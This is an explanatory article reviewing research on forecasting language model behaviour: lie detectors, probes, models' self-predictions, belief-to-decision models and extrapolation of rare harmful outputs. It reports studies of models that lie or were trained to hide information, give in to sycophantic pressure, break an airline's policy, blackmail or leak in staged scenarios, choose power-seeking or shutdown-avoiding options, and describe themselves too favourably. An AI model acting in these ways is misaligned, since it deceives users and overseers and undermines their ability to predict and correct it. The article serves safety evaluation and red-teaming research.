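The replies can also be used to identify the model, which matters to a customer who pays for a large model and may be getting a cheaper one. A classifier separated GPT-4o-mini from GPT-3.5 and two Llama models with an AUROC of 0.998. It also distinguished a Llama model from a copy with its weights stored less precisely, a common way to save money, with AUROCs of at least 0.97. Adding a harmless instruction to be "helpful and cautious" barely changed the replies, and a classifier trained to detect it was right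 only 54% of the time.

### The earlier lie detector

The idea of classifying a model by its replies to fixed questions came from work on lying. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 to lie or to be truthful, asked it 48 unrelated questions after each answer, and trained a logistic regression on the yes-or-no replies. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt.

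Some of the follow-up questions were about lying, and others were about simple facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The rest, including one in an invented language, had no clear answer. Asking "Did you just lie?" didn't work, because GPT-3.5 never answered yes.

The detector scored close to 1.0 on new lies that GPT-3.5 told when instructed to lie. It scored 0.76 on role-plays that gave the model a reason to lie but didn't instruct it to, such as selling a dog breed with health problems. When a user suggested a wrong answer and the model agreed, the score was 0.42, worse than guessing. Using the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of the replies raised that score to 0.74.

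The detector partly forecast the model's behavior, as its output correlated strongly with the chance that the model would lie in later replies (r between 0.84 and 0.96). It gave false alarms when a prompt made the model likely to lie but it hadn't yet lied, and it missed lies when the model had instructions to be truthful from then on. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's answer with a false one, the detector still gave a low probability of lying.

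Later tests of the detector have been less encouraging. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) retrained it separately for each model they studied. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The median was 0.85 on models that lied because of a prompt, but 0.50 on versions of the same models that the researchers had trained to hide something. AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.62.

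One of these models used feminine forms when translating a user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The detector also did badly when a prompt, rather than training, produced this behaviour. Its performance therefore seems to depend on the kind of lie, as well as on how the model came to tell it.

White-box access didn't solve the problem. In the same tests, one activation probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and another's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, detectors that could read every hidden layer averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on new types.

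### Forecasts before the model has answered

Yes-or-no questions predict errors much better when asked after the model has answered than before. On the two factual datasets, the Llama models' replies to "Will you answer this question correctly?" predicted errors with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.56. Their replies to a similar question asked after the answer had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict which answer Llama 3.1 8B would choose after writing out an explanation. The probes used the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had produced any output. The researchers set a confidence threshold above which a probe was right at least 90% of the time on separate validation examples. If the probe's confidence exceeded the threshold, the system returned its prediction. Otherwise,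 the model answered as usual.

Across 27 datasets, this reduced the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. Similar probes predicted whether the model would refuse a request. Their confidence was high enough to make a prediction on 83% of prompts in a set of harmful and harmless requests, but on only 15% in one set of answerable and unanswerable questions. They did worse when the model's output was longer.

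Ashok and May's probes performed close to chance at predicting whether an answer would be wrong. The researchers suggested that a probe can't detect an error that the model lacks the knowledge to recognise. Other results show that probes can predict correctness in some settings. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions. The probes also predicted correctness on other knowledge datasets, doing better than black-box methods and the models' stated confidence. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone.

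Long reasoning makes these forecasts harder. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe predicted the success of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with an AUROC of only 0.64 when the model was set to reason at length. A small neural network using the same activations reached 0.76, so the activations from before the reasoning began contained some information that the linear probe couldn't use.

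## Asking a model what it would do and what it believes

Follow-up questions can help predict a model's errors even when its replies are false. A more direct method is to ask the model how it would behave and treat the answer as true. This would be especially useful for situations that are expensive or dangerous to test.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models to predict their own behaviour. They tested each frontier model with and without a short period of reasoning, making twelve set-ups in all. The models predicted their own behaviour poorly, and no better than they predicted the behaviour of AI agents in general.

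### What the models had to predict

Blandfort and Pawar used nine tests of behaviour. Some were short exchanges, such as answering exam questions or choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points. Others gave the model tools and a longer job, such as acting as an airline's customer-service agent. They divided each test into conditions, measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each condition, and asked the model to predict those rates.

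One test measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 exam subjects, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. Each subject is a condition, and its rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes.

To get a self-report, the researchers described the situation to the model, one subject at a time, and asked how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. Llama 3.3 70B replied 0% for every subject. The researchers then showed it the exact questions and objections, asked for a prediction on each one, and averaged the predictions within each subject. These averages correlated with the measured rates at r = 0.20. The average rate at which other models gave in on each subject had a stronger correlation, r = 0.37, and computing it didn't involve asking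 Llama anything.

The study's main score is a correlation of this kind, across the conditions of one test for one model. A method that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0. Because a correlation doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, Blandfort and Pawar measured that separately. They chose their prompts using one set of conditions, wrote down what they expected, and then scored the methods once on a second set.

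### What a perfect forecast could score

Even a perfect forecaster would not reach r = 1, because the measured rates contain sampling noise. Let the measured rate be y = t + e, where t is the true rate and e is noise unrelated to t. The correlation between the true and measured rates is then

r(t, y) = √(var(t) / (var(t) + var(e))).

The noise ceiling is the highest correlation a method can be expected to reach when the rates it predicts are measured with noise. Suppose the true rates average 0.5 and vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 0.15, which is a variance of 0.0225. With 20 questions per subject, the noise adds a variance of about 0.25/20 = 0.0125, for a total of 0.035. The ceiling is then √(0.0225/0.035), or about 0.80, so a method that scores 0.4 has reached half the best possible score.

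Blandfort and Pawar estimated a ceiling for each of the 108 combinations of a set-up and a test by simulating repeated measurements. They dropped 15 combinations. In nine, the model never showed the behaviour, so there were no riskier and safer conditions to tell apart. In the other six, the noise was larger than the real differences between conditions.

They also estimated how much of each model's behaviour was its own. If r_pool is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling, the model-specific share of the variation is

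1 − (r_pool / c)².

With r_pool = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models mostly score lower on the same subjects, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. There was therefore little room to detect good self-knowledge on the exam, but plenty with the airline.

### Removing the model from the question

To test whether a model's answer is about itself, the researchers also asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". They then checked whether other models' answers about themselves predicted the first model's behavior as well as its own answers did. The table gives mean correlations across the tests and set-ups.

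| Forecast | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The model predicts its own rates from a description | +0.04 |
| The model predicts the rates of AI agents in general from a description | +0.16 |
| The model chooses which of two situations would make it more likely to act | +0.22 |
| The model predicts its own rates after seeing its record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| A different model (Claude Sonnet 4) makes predictions from the same record | +0.28 |
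| The model predicts its own rates from the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model predicts the rates of AI agents in general from the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves from the exact test items | +0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

Seeing the exact items improved the forecasts, but asking about the model itself did not. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the difference between the self-prediction and the general prediction at −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.03. On average, a model's predictions about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of the other models.

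The best evidence that models have some self-knowledge comes from combining the methods. After the researchers accounted for the average behaviour of other models, self-predictions from the exact items still correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.12, and the interval excluded zero. Models may know a little about themselves, or reading the items may reveal something about AI behaviour that the average of these particular models missed.

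Larger models didn't clearly do better. On four of the short tests, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

### When other models are a poor guide

Averaging other models' behaviour gave the best forecasts overall, but it requires test results for those models in the same conditions. It can help predict how a new model will do on an expensive test that older models have already taken, but not how it will behave in a situation where no model has been tested.

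It also failed on the airline test, with a correlation of −0.09. In this test, an agent has to follow a policy of about 1,300 words while a simulated customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids. The software allows the forbidden change, so only the agent's refusal prevents it. Different models gave in to different demands, so the average was a poor guide to any one of them.

The minus sign means very little because the final scoring used only seven conditions, and the correlation between two unrelated sets of seven numbers has a standard deviation of about 1/√6, or 0.41. The same predictor scored +0.32 on the conditions the researchers had used to choose their prompts. No other method did well on the seven conditions either, and the best, the average of other models' self-predictions, scored +0.24.

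On one test, watching how a model behaved predicted its actions better than any form of asking it. The test uses staged office scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. A second model wrote new scenarios from short descriptions of the originals, and the researchers measured how often the tested models did these things in the new scenarios. These rates correlated at 0.56 with behaviour in the originals, compared with 0.30 for the average of other models.

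Surprisingly, the correlation fell to 0.27 when the scenario writer could see the original prompts. Its scenarios copied the format, an email inbox, but rarely recreated the pressures that had led to harmful choices. Models behaved well in nearly all imitations of the lethal scenario, although rates of harmful behaviour in the original reached 85%. Across all nine tests, new scenarios written from descriptions scored only 0.14, so this method isn't dependable either.

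### Flattering answers

Models also described themselves too favourably. When predicting their behaviour from a description, they underestimated how often they would misbehave by 19 percentage points on average. The gap was largest, at 42 points, on a test where a model can finish its task by using a forbidden tool, which every model predicted it would never do.

On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 15 points when they had only a description of the test and 9 when they saw the exact test items. One reason seems to be that models tend to answer "would you" with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", but give an estimate when asked about a typical assistant. In one comparison, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about assistants in general.

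Asking about AI agents in general reduces this bias on average, but it can lead models to overestimate the behaviour. In the test where models could choose wrong answers to score points, their self-reports were 2 percentage points too low, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 percentage points too high. Explaining the test more fully didn't help. When the description stated that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer to score points, one small Gemini model's average prediction for itself dropped from 75% to zero.

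### Comparing models by what they say about themselves

The correlations so far compare situations for one model at a time. A buyer choosing between models needs to know whether the model that describes itself as more cautious really is more cautious than the others.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with a new questionnaire. Earlier researchers had mostly given models personality questionnaires written for humans, so a poor match between answers and behaviour might only have meant that the questions didn't suit chatbots. Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers, and had each model answer each item 30 times. A statistical analysis grouped 100 items into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

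Contreras then collected open-ended replies from the same models, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings averaged 0.09 across the five traits, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the low average, since correlations between 0.55 and 0.78 would still have been possible. The ratings were most reliable for guardedness, yet self-reported guardedness correlated with them at −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models the interval included zero, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a reply (r = 0.12).

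The models' answers changed very little when the questionnaire was repeated, so consistency is not evidence that a self-description is accurate. Agreement with other language models isn't strong evidence either. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against language-model ratings would probably have concluded that it worked.

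Models' advice to users can also differ from the dispositions they report. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, turned questionnaire statements into more than 2,200 everyday dilemmas and asked 25 models what the user should do. Models often endorsed thinking before acting, then recommended the impulsive option. A single sample of a model's advice predicts its other advice on the same dilemma much better than its questionnaire answers do. Even when people were evenly split on a dilemma, a model gave its more common recommendation in over 91% of samples on average, so two samples should match roughly 84% of the time or more (0.91² + 0.09² ≈ 0.84).

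Models do somewhat better at describing their working habits. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and recorded 23 habits, such as whether a model asks the user questions before answering. The habits were stable enough that a model's profile from half the tasks was closer to its own profile from the other half than to any other model's about 90% of the time.

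Fourteen of the models also answered multiple-choice questions about their habits. Their answers matched their most common behaviour on 51% of the habits, compared with 33% for random choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score, at 35%, and GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest, at 70%. Random choice is a weak baseline, though. The models' profiles were fairly similar, so the most common behaviour among the other models might well have been a better forecast.

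### Training a model to predict itself

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict properties of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, and a second model to predict the first, using the first model's actual behaviour as training data. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, and it stayed accurate after the researchers deliberately changed its behaviour. They concluded that it had privileged access, meaning information about itself that the second model couldn't learn from the first model's outputs. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones and on tasks unlike those in training.

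In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) looked for privileged access in models without this training. They asked open models for judgements about language and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because training might create an ability that models otherwise lack.

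Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on newer models and got a similar improvement. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its next reply rose from 46% to 74%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 43%. But the mean correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour on the behavioural tests rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Learning to predict its reply to one prompt had not taught it how often it would behave in a certain way across many prompts.

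Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models on their own measured rates to predict how much more readily they endorse a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". On 40 categories of question left out of training, the correlation between prediction and behaviour rose from 0.76 to about 0.95 for Gemma 4 31B, and from −0.17 to about 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

However, the training changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. For Llama 3.3 70B, the quantity shifted by 0.27 on average, so what the model had learned about itself was partly out of date when training ended. A developer could remeasure and retrain the model, but each round might change the behaviour again.

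Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. Gemma's self-reports on the demographic-bias test improved by 0.41, but training also made Gemma more typical, so the average behaviour of other models predicted it better too, by 0.12. The remaining gain of 0.29 seems specific to Gemma's self-knowledge. The four models made no consistent gains on the other tests. Whether a model can report a habit that someone planted in it, or foresee the effects of further training, is a separate question.

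Models may have some access to their current internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, Anthropic, 2025) reported that models could sometimes detect concepts researchers had inserted into their activations, and that the most capable models did best. But detecting a current state is very different from predicting how often the model will give in to an insistent customer.

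### From a belief to a decision

Asking a model what it believes has worked much better than asking what it would do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models how likely something was in a particular case, then used the answers to predict the models' decisions about that case.

The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical cases, a model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease and whether to screen for it. In the Werewolf cases, it read transcripts of a game in which some players secretly work against the rest, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the social-science cases, it judged which of two experimental conditions would produce the higher average result.

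The models received 16 prompts about each case. In three, they had to say how likely the event was, as a number, as a range, or in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, they had to make a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The rest framed the same choice in one of three ways: as an instruction to act above a stated probability, as a comparison of how bad two kinds of mistake would be, or as a bet.

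The framings are equivalent for someone who maximises expected value. Suppose a bet wins r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when

p > 1/(r + 1).

A bet that wins nine points is worth taking when p is above 10%. This matches an instruction to screen when the risk is above 10%, or a statement that missing a case is nine times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

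Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. They call it the model's belief. The chance that the model takes action j is

P(action j | z) = σ(α_j + β_j · ln(z/(1 − z))),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The slope β_j must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when ln(z/(1 − z)) = −α_j/β_j. If this tipping point is 10% and β_j is 2, the formula gives an 84% chance of screening when z is 20% and an 18% chance when z is 5%. The probability that the model states is assumed to vary randomly around z.

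The researchers estimated α_j, β_j and the other constants from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred the likely values of z from some of the model's answers and used those values to predict the rest. In one version they predicted all 13 decisions from the three likelihood answers, and in another they did the reverse.

For the most capable models, the forecasts explained between 60% and 90% of the variation in the answers (R²), compared with always predicting the average answer to each prompt. They ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of answers correctly. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing a second hidden number or a more flexible curve made almost no difference, so one number was enough for these decisions.

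A forecaster often doesn't need all the answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the above-chance ranking performance that all the other answers gave together.

A model's stated probability isn't always enough to predict when it will act. GPT-5.6 Terra's tipping points were close to the instructed thresholds in all three framings. Weaker models' tipping points depended on the wording, and these models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. Someone who predicts a weaker model's actions by comparing its stated probability with the instructed threshold will therefore make mistakes. Fitting α_j and β_j to the model's earlier decisions corrects for this, as long as its errors are consistent.

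### Unseen framings and domains

Earlier decisions may not be available for a new kind of prompt. Smolin and Wilder therefore used a version of the formula that can be applied without them:

P(action j | z) = σ(α + β · [ln(z/(1 − z)) − ln(τ_j/(1 − τ_j))]).

Here τ_j is the threshold that the prompt implies, such as 10% for the bet that wins nine points. The constants α and β are now the same for every prompt, so the formula can forecast any decision whose threshold is known.

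The researchers estimated the constants from two framings and predicted decisions in the third. They then estimated them from two domains and predicted decisions in the other, and finally changed the framing and the domain together. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and R² was about 0.6 to 0.8. Weaker models lost much more accuracy when the framing or domain changed.

In these tests, the forecaster still had access to some of the model's other decisions about the same case. Using only the likelihood answers gave similar results, although R² was lower when the formula from the other domains was applied to Werewolf.

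The study lacks a control like the one in *Strangers to Themselves*. Most models will probably give a high estimate for an elderly patient with diabetes and heart disease, so one model's estimate might predict another model's decision nearly as well as that model's own estimate does. Smolin and Wilder didn't test this, so their results don't show that a model has special access to its own beliefs. The method can be useful to a forecaster either way.

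A model's answers depend on the particular conversation. In one experiment, two models wrote several separate lines of reasoning about the same case and gave a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Forecasts were usually better when the stated probability and the decision followed the same reasoning. A forecaster should therefore ask for the probability in the conversation where the model will make its decision, or in a copy of it.

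### Why beliefs may predict more than self-descriptions

A model that estimates a patient's risk and then decides whether to screen must judge the same patient both times, whereas a question about how often it gives in to users concerns many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's activations represent features of the reply it is about to give, but not how often it behaves a certain way across situations. On this view, training can teach a model to report features of its next reply, but it can teach the model how often it does something only as a separate fact for each kind of situation. They present this as a hypothesis and didn't examine any activations.

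Models predicted their own behavior poorly even when shown the exact test items, with an average score of only 0.24. They did best on exam accuracy, at 0.43, where the model mainly had to judge whether it could answer a question correctly, which is close to a belief about a case. Even there, the average of other models' self-predictions scored 0.62, so much of the signal probably came from how hard the questions were. In the sycophancy test, the model also had to predict how it would react to a user's objection.

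Embarrassing questions probably explain only part of the difference. Admitting to rule-breaking makes a model look bad, whereas estimating kidney disease doesn't affect how it looks. But asking about AI agents in general removed much of the flattering bias, and the mean correlation was still only 0.28.

The decisions were also easier to predict. Most of Smolin and Wilder's prompts told the model when to act, so if the model followed instructions, knowing its belief was nearly enough to predict its decision. Each decision was a single choice between two options, with no tools and nobody pressing the model to change its mind. In the airline test, the difficulty is predicting whether the agent will follow the rule. An agent may be certain that changing a booking breaks the airline's policy and still change it when the customer keeps asking.

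## Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A model that gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million will probably pass a test of 1,000 prompts. If people then send it a billion prompts, it will give about 1,000 dangerous answers. The rule of three can't exclude a failure rate this low, because its upper bound after 1,000 prompts without a failure is far higher. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from a test with no failures by measuring how close the model came to failing on each prompt. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

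### Elicitation probability

The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that the model's answer to it, sampled at random, shows a given behaviour. Suppose a tester sends a model two harmful requests, once each, and it refuses both. The tester would record two passes, but the elicitation probability for complying might be one in 50 for the first request and one in ten billion for the second, and a pass-or-fail record doesn't show the difference.

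Testing each request once can miss many harmful answers that appear with repeated sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B always picked the likeliest next token, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

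There are two main ways to measure an elicitation probability. A tester who can read token probabilities can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in one fixed harmful text. This takes a single pass through the model, but it misses every other wording of the same answer. A tester with only black-box access has to count harmful answers in repeated samples, and 100 samples usually can't distinguish an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 from zero.

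### Measures of risk in use

Suppose people will send the model n prompts, with elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n. Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk.

The worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities. It tells the developer how well the most effective prompt works.

The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 0.5, these are the prompts that produce the behaviour more often than not.

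The aggregate risk is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once if the model answers each prompt once:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce a failure. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing one, the worst-query risk is only 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is about 63%.

To forecast any of these measures, a developer needs to know how high the rarest elicitation probabilities go. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches, which serves as the forecast of the worst-query risk for n prompts. To forecast the behaviour frequency, the developer finds the n′ at which Q(n′) = τ and takes 1/n′. To forecast the aggregate risk, the developer draws elicitation probabilities at random, taking the common ones from the test and the rare ones from the forecast. But a test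 of 1,000 prompts can't measure Q(100,000) directly, so the developer has to extrapolate.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A higher score means a higher probability. As p goes from 0 to 1, the score goes from minus infinity to infinity, so any score the forecaster extrapolates to corresponds to a valid probability.

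Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest of many independent scores tends under fairly general conditions towards one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel family, whose survival function is

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. For high scores, the inner term ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is small, and 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε. Taking logarithms gives

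log S(ψ) ≈ −ψ/β + μ/β = aψ + b,

which is a straight line with a negative slope a. Their reason for choosing the Gumbel family is an analogy with the way a model's error falls during training, not a proof.

The forecaster takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits the line by least squares. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as roughly the top 0.1% and the tenth highest as roughly the top 1%. To forecast the score Q_ψ(n) that one prompt in n reaches, set S to 1/n and solve:

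log(1/n) = a·Q_ψ(n) + b
−log n − b = a·Q_ψ(n)
Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints the last line with log n − b instead of log n + b, but the minus sign doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the correct sign. Converting the score back into a probability gives Q(n) = exp(−e^(−Q_ψ(n))).

### A worked example

Suppose the top 1% of test prompts reach an elicitation probability of 0.000001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.0001. The values of −log p are 13.8 and 9.2, so −log p shrinks by a third when prompts become ten times rarer. A straight line in the scores means that it keeps shrinking by a third with each further factor of ten:

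| Prompts | −log p | Forecast of the worst prompt's elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The test of 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no failures, because even its worst prompt fails only once in 10,000 attempts. Yet the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about once in 60 attempts. If the line continues, about one prompt in 2.6 million would fail in at least 10% of attempts.

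The example also shows that the sign matters. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For 100,000 prompts, the correct formula gives a score of −1.41, or 1.7%, while the printed formula gives 5.46, or 99.6%. Jones and colleagues presumably used the correct formula in their experiments, since errors like this would have ruined their results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

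The main experiments concern misuse. Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and generated 100,000 prompts for each with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that hadn't had the usual training to refuse. They divided these prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to simulate deployments, then compared the forecast for each deployment with the measured elicitation probabilities. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all of which are now old.

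The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the test scores, so ordinary prompts influence its forecasts much more than the most dangerous ones do. This fit treats the elicitation probabilities as following a kind of log-normal distribution. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from experiments on misaligned actions.

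| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk (from 1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large, though the baseline's 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The errors also vary widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of more than 2,000. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives only the better figure of 86%, for forecasts from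 900 prompts to 90,000.

The direction of the errors matters too, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline did so in 72%. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 but barely changed the baseline's.

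In most of these experiments, the behaviour measured was one exact sentence or a key word within it. A model can give the same dangerous information in many other words, so the true risk is higher than the risk of that sentence. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 from assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test.

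In some cases, no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but some deployment prompt did. The method predicted this in 75% of these cases. That is a detection rate, so it doesn't measure how often the method would give a false alarm.

### Power-seeking and red-teaming

In another set of experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast misaligned actions by a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a patient medical assistant or a practical sales assistant. Under these prompts, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. In one question, the model chooses between creating a government agency's new policies and analysing its existing ones, and creating them counts as power-seeking. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model chooses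 the misaligned option.

The forecasts' average error in the highest elicitation probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. But on many questions, at least one system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned option the more likely one, so a developer could find those without a forecast. On the remaining questions, the forecasts had a much smaller advantage, with an error of 14 points compared with 18 for the baseline. When the researchers scored system prompts on random sets of ten questions, the baseline was slightly more accurate, with an error of 6 points compared with 7. They also caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does on an open-ended task.

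The last experiment was about red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer with a fixed budget can have a cheap model write many attack prompts or an expensive model write fewer, better ones. Jones and colleagues forecast which option would find the most effective prompt. Their forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, while always giving the more common answer would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The 54% covers all settings, so it isn't a fair baseline for the 79%.

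The forecasts tended to be too high, especially when they extrapolated further beyond the test. This could bias a red-teamer towards the cheap model, because its forecast requires a longer extrapolation.

### What the straight line depends on

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in their experiments because they randomly split one set of generated prompts. In real use, attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and customers find new uses for a model. The wording of a request also matters. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target, and one rewording raised Qwen2.5 7B's elicitation probability from 0.02% to 45%. A test that covers every topic but only one style of asking could therefore make the forecast far too low.

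A test drawn from the same distribution as deployment can still be too small to include the most dangerous kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is in a language in which the model rarely refuses. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from prompts in other languages.

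Schwarzer and Niekum found errors of this sort on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts of the highest scores were too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to show a large error, they randomly split the prompts into 250 for the test and 2,050 for deployment. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, and the worst deployment prompts scored well above the line.

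The method also depends heavily on a few data points. If the top 0.1% in the worked example had reached 0.0003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 6.1%. If it had reached 0.00003, the forecast would be 0.27%. The first forecast is 23 times the second, though each results from only a roughly threefold error at one end of the line. Researchers can easily make errors of that size when they estimate elicitation probabilities by sampling.

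The fit also contributes to the tendency to overestimate. The method assumes that about one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest of 1,000 scores. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the highest score is on average rarer than this on the logarithmic scale the line uses, so the line makes high scores look too common. Assigning the ranks differently can correct this, but the random variation remains.

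A good fit to the test data is only weak evidence that a forecast is reliable. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) used a related method to estimate how heavy the tail of a model's toxicity scores was. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to change the tail substantially, and the fit passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the estimated change was about 30 times smaller.

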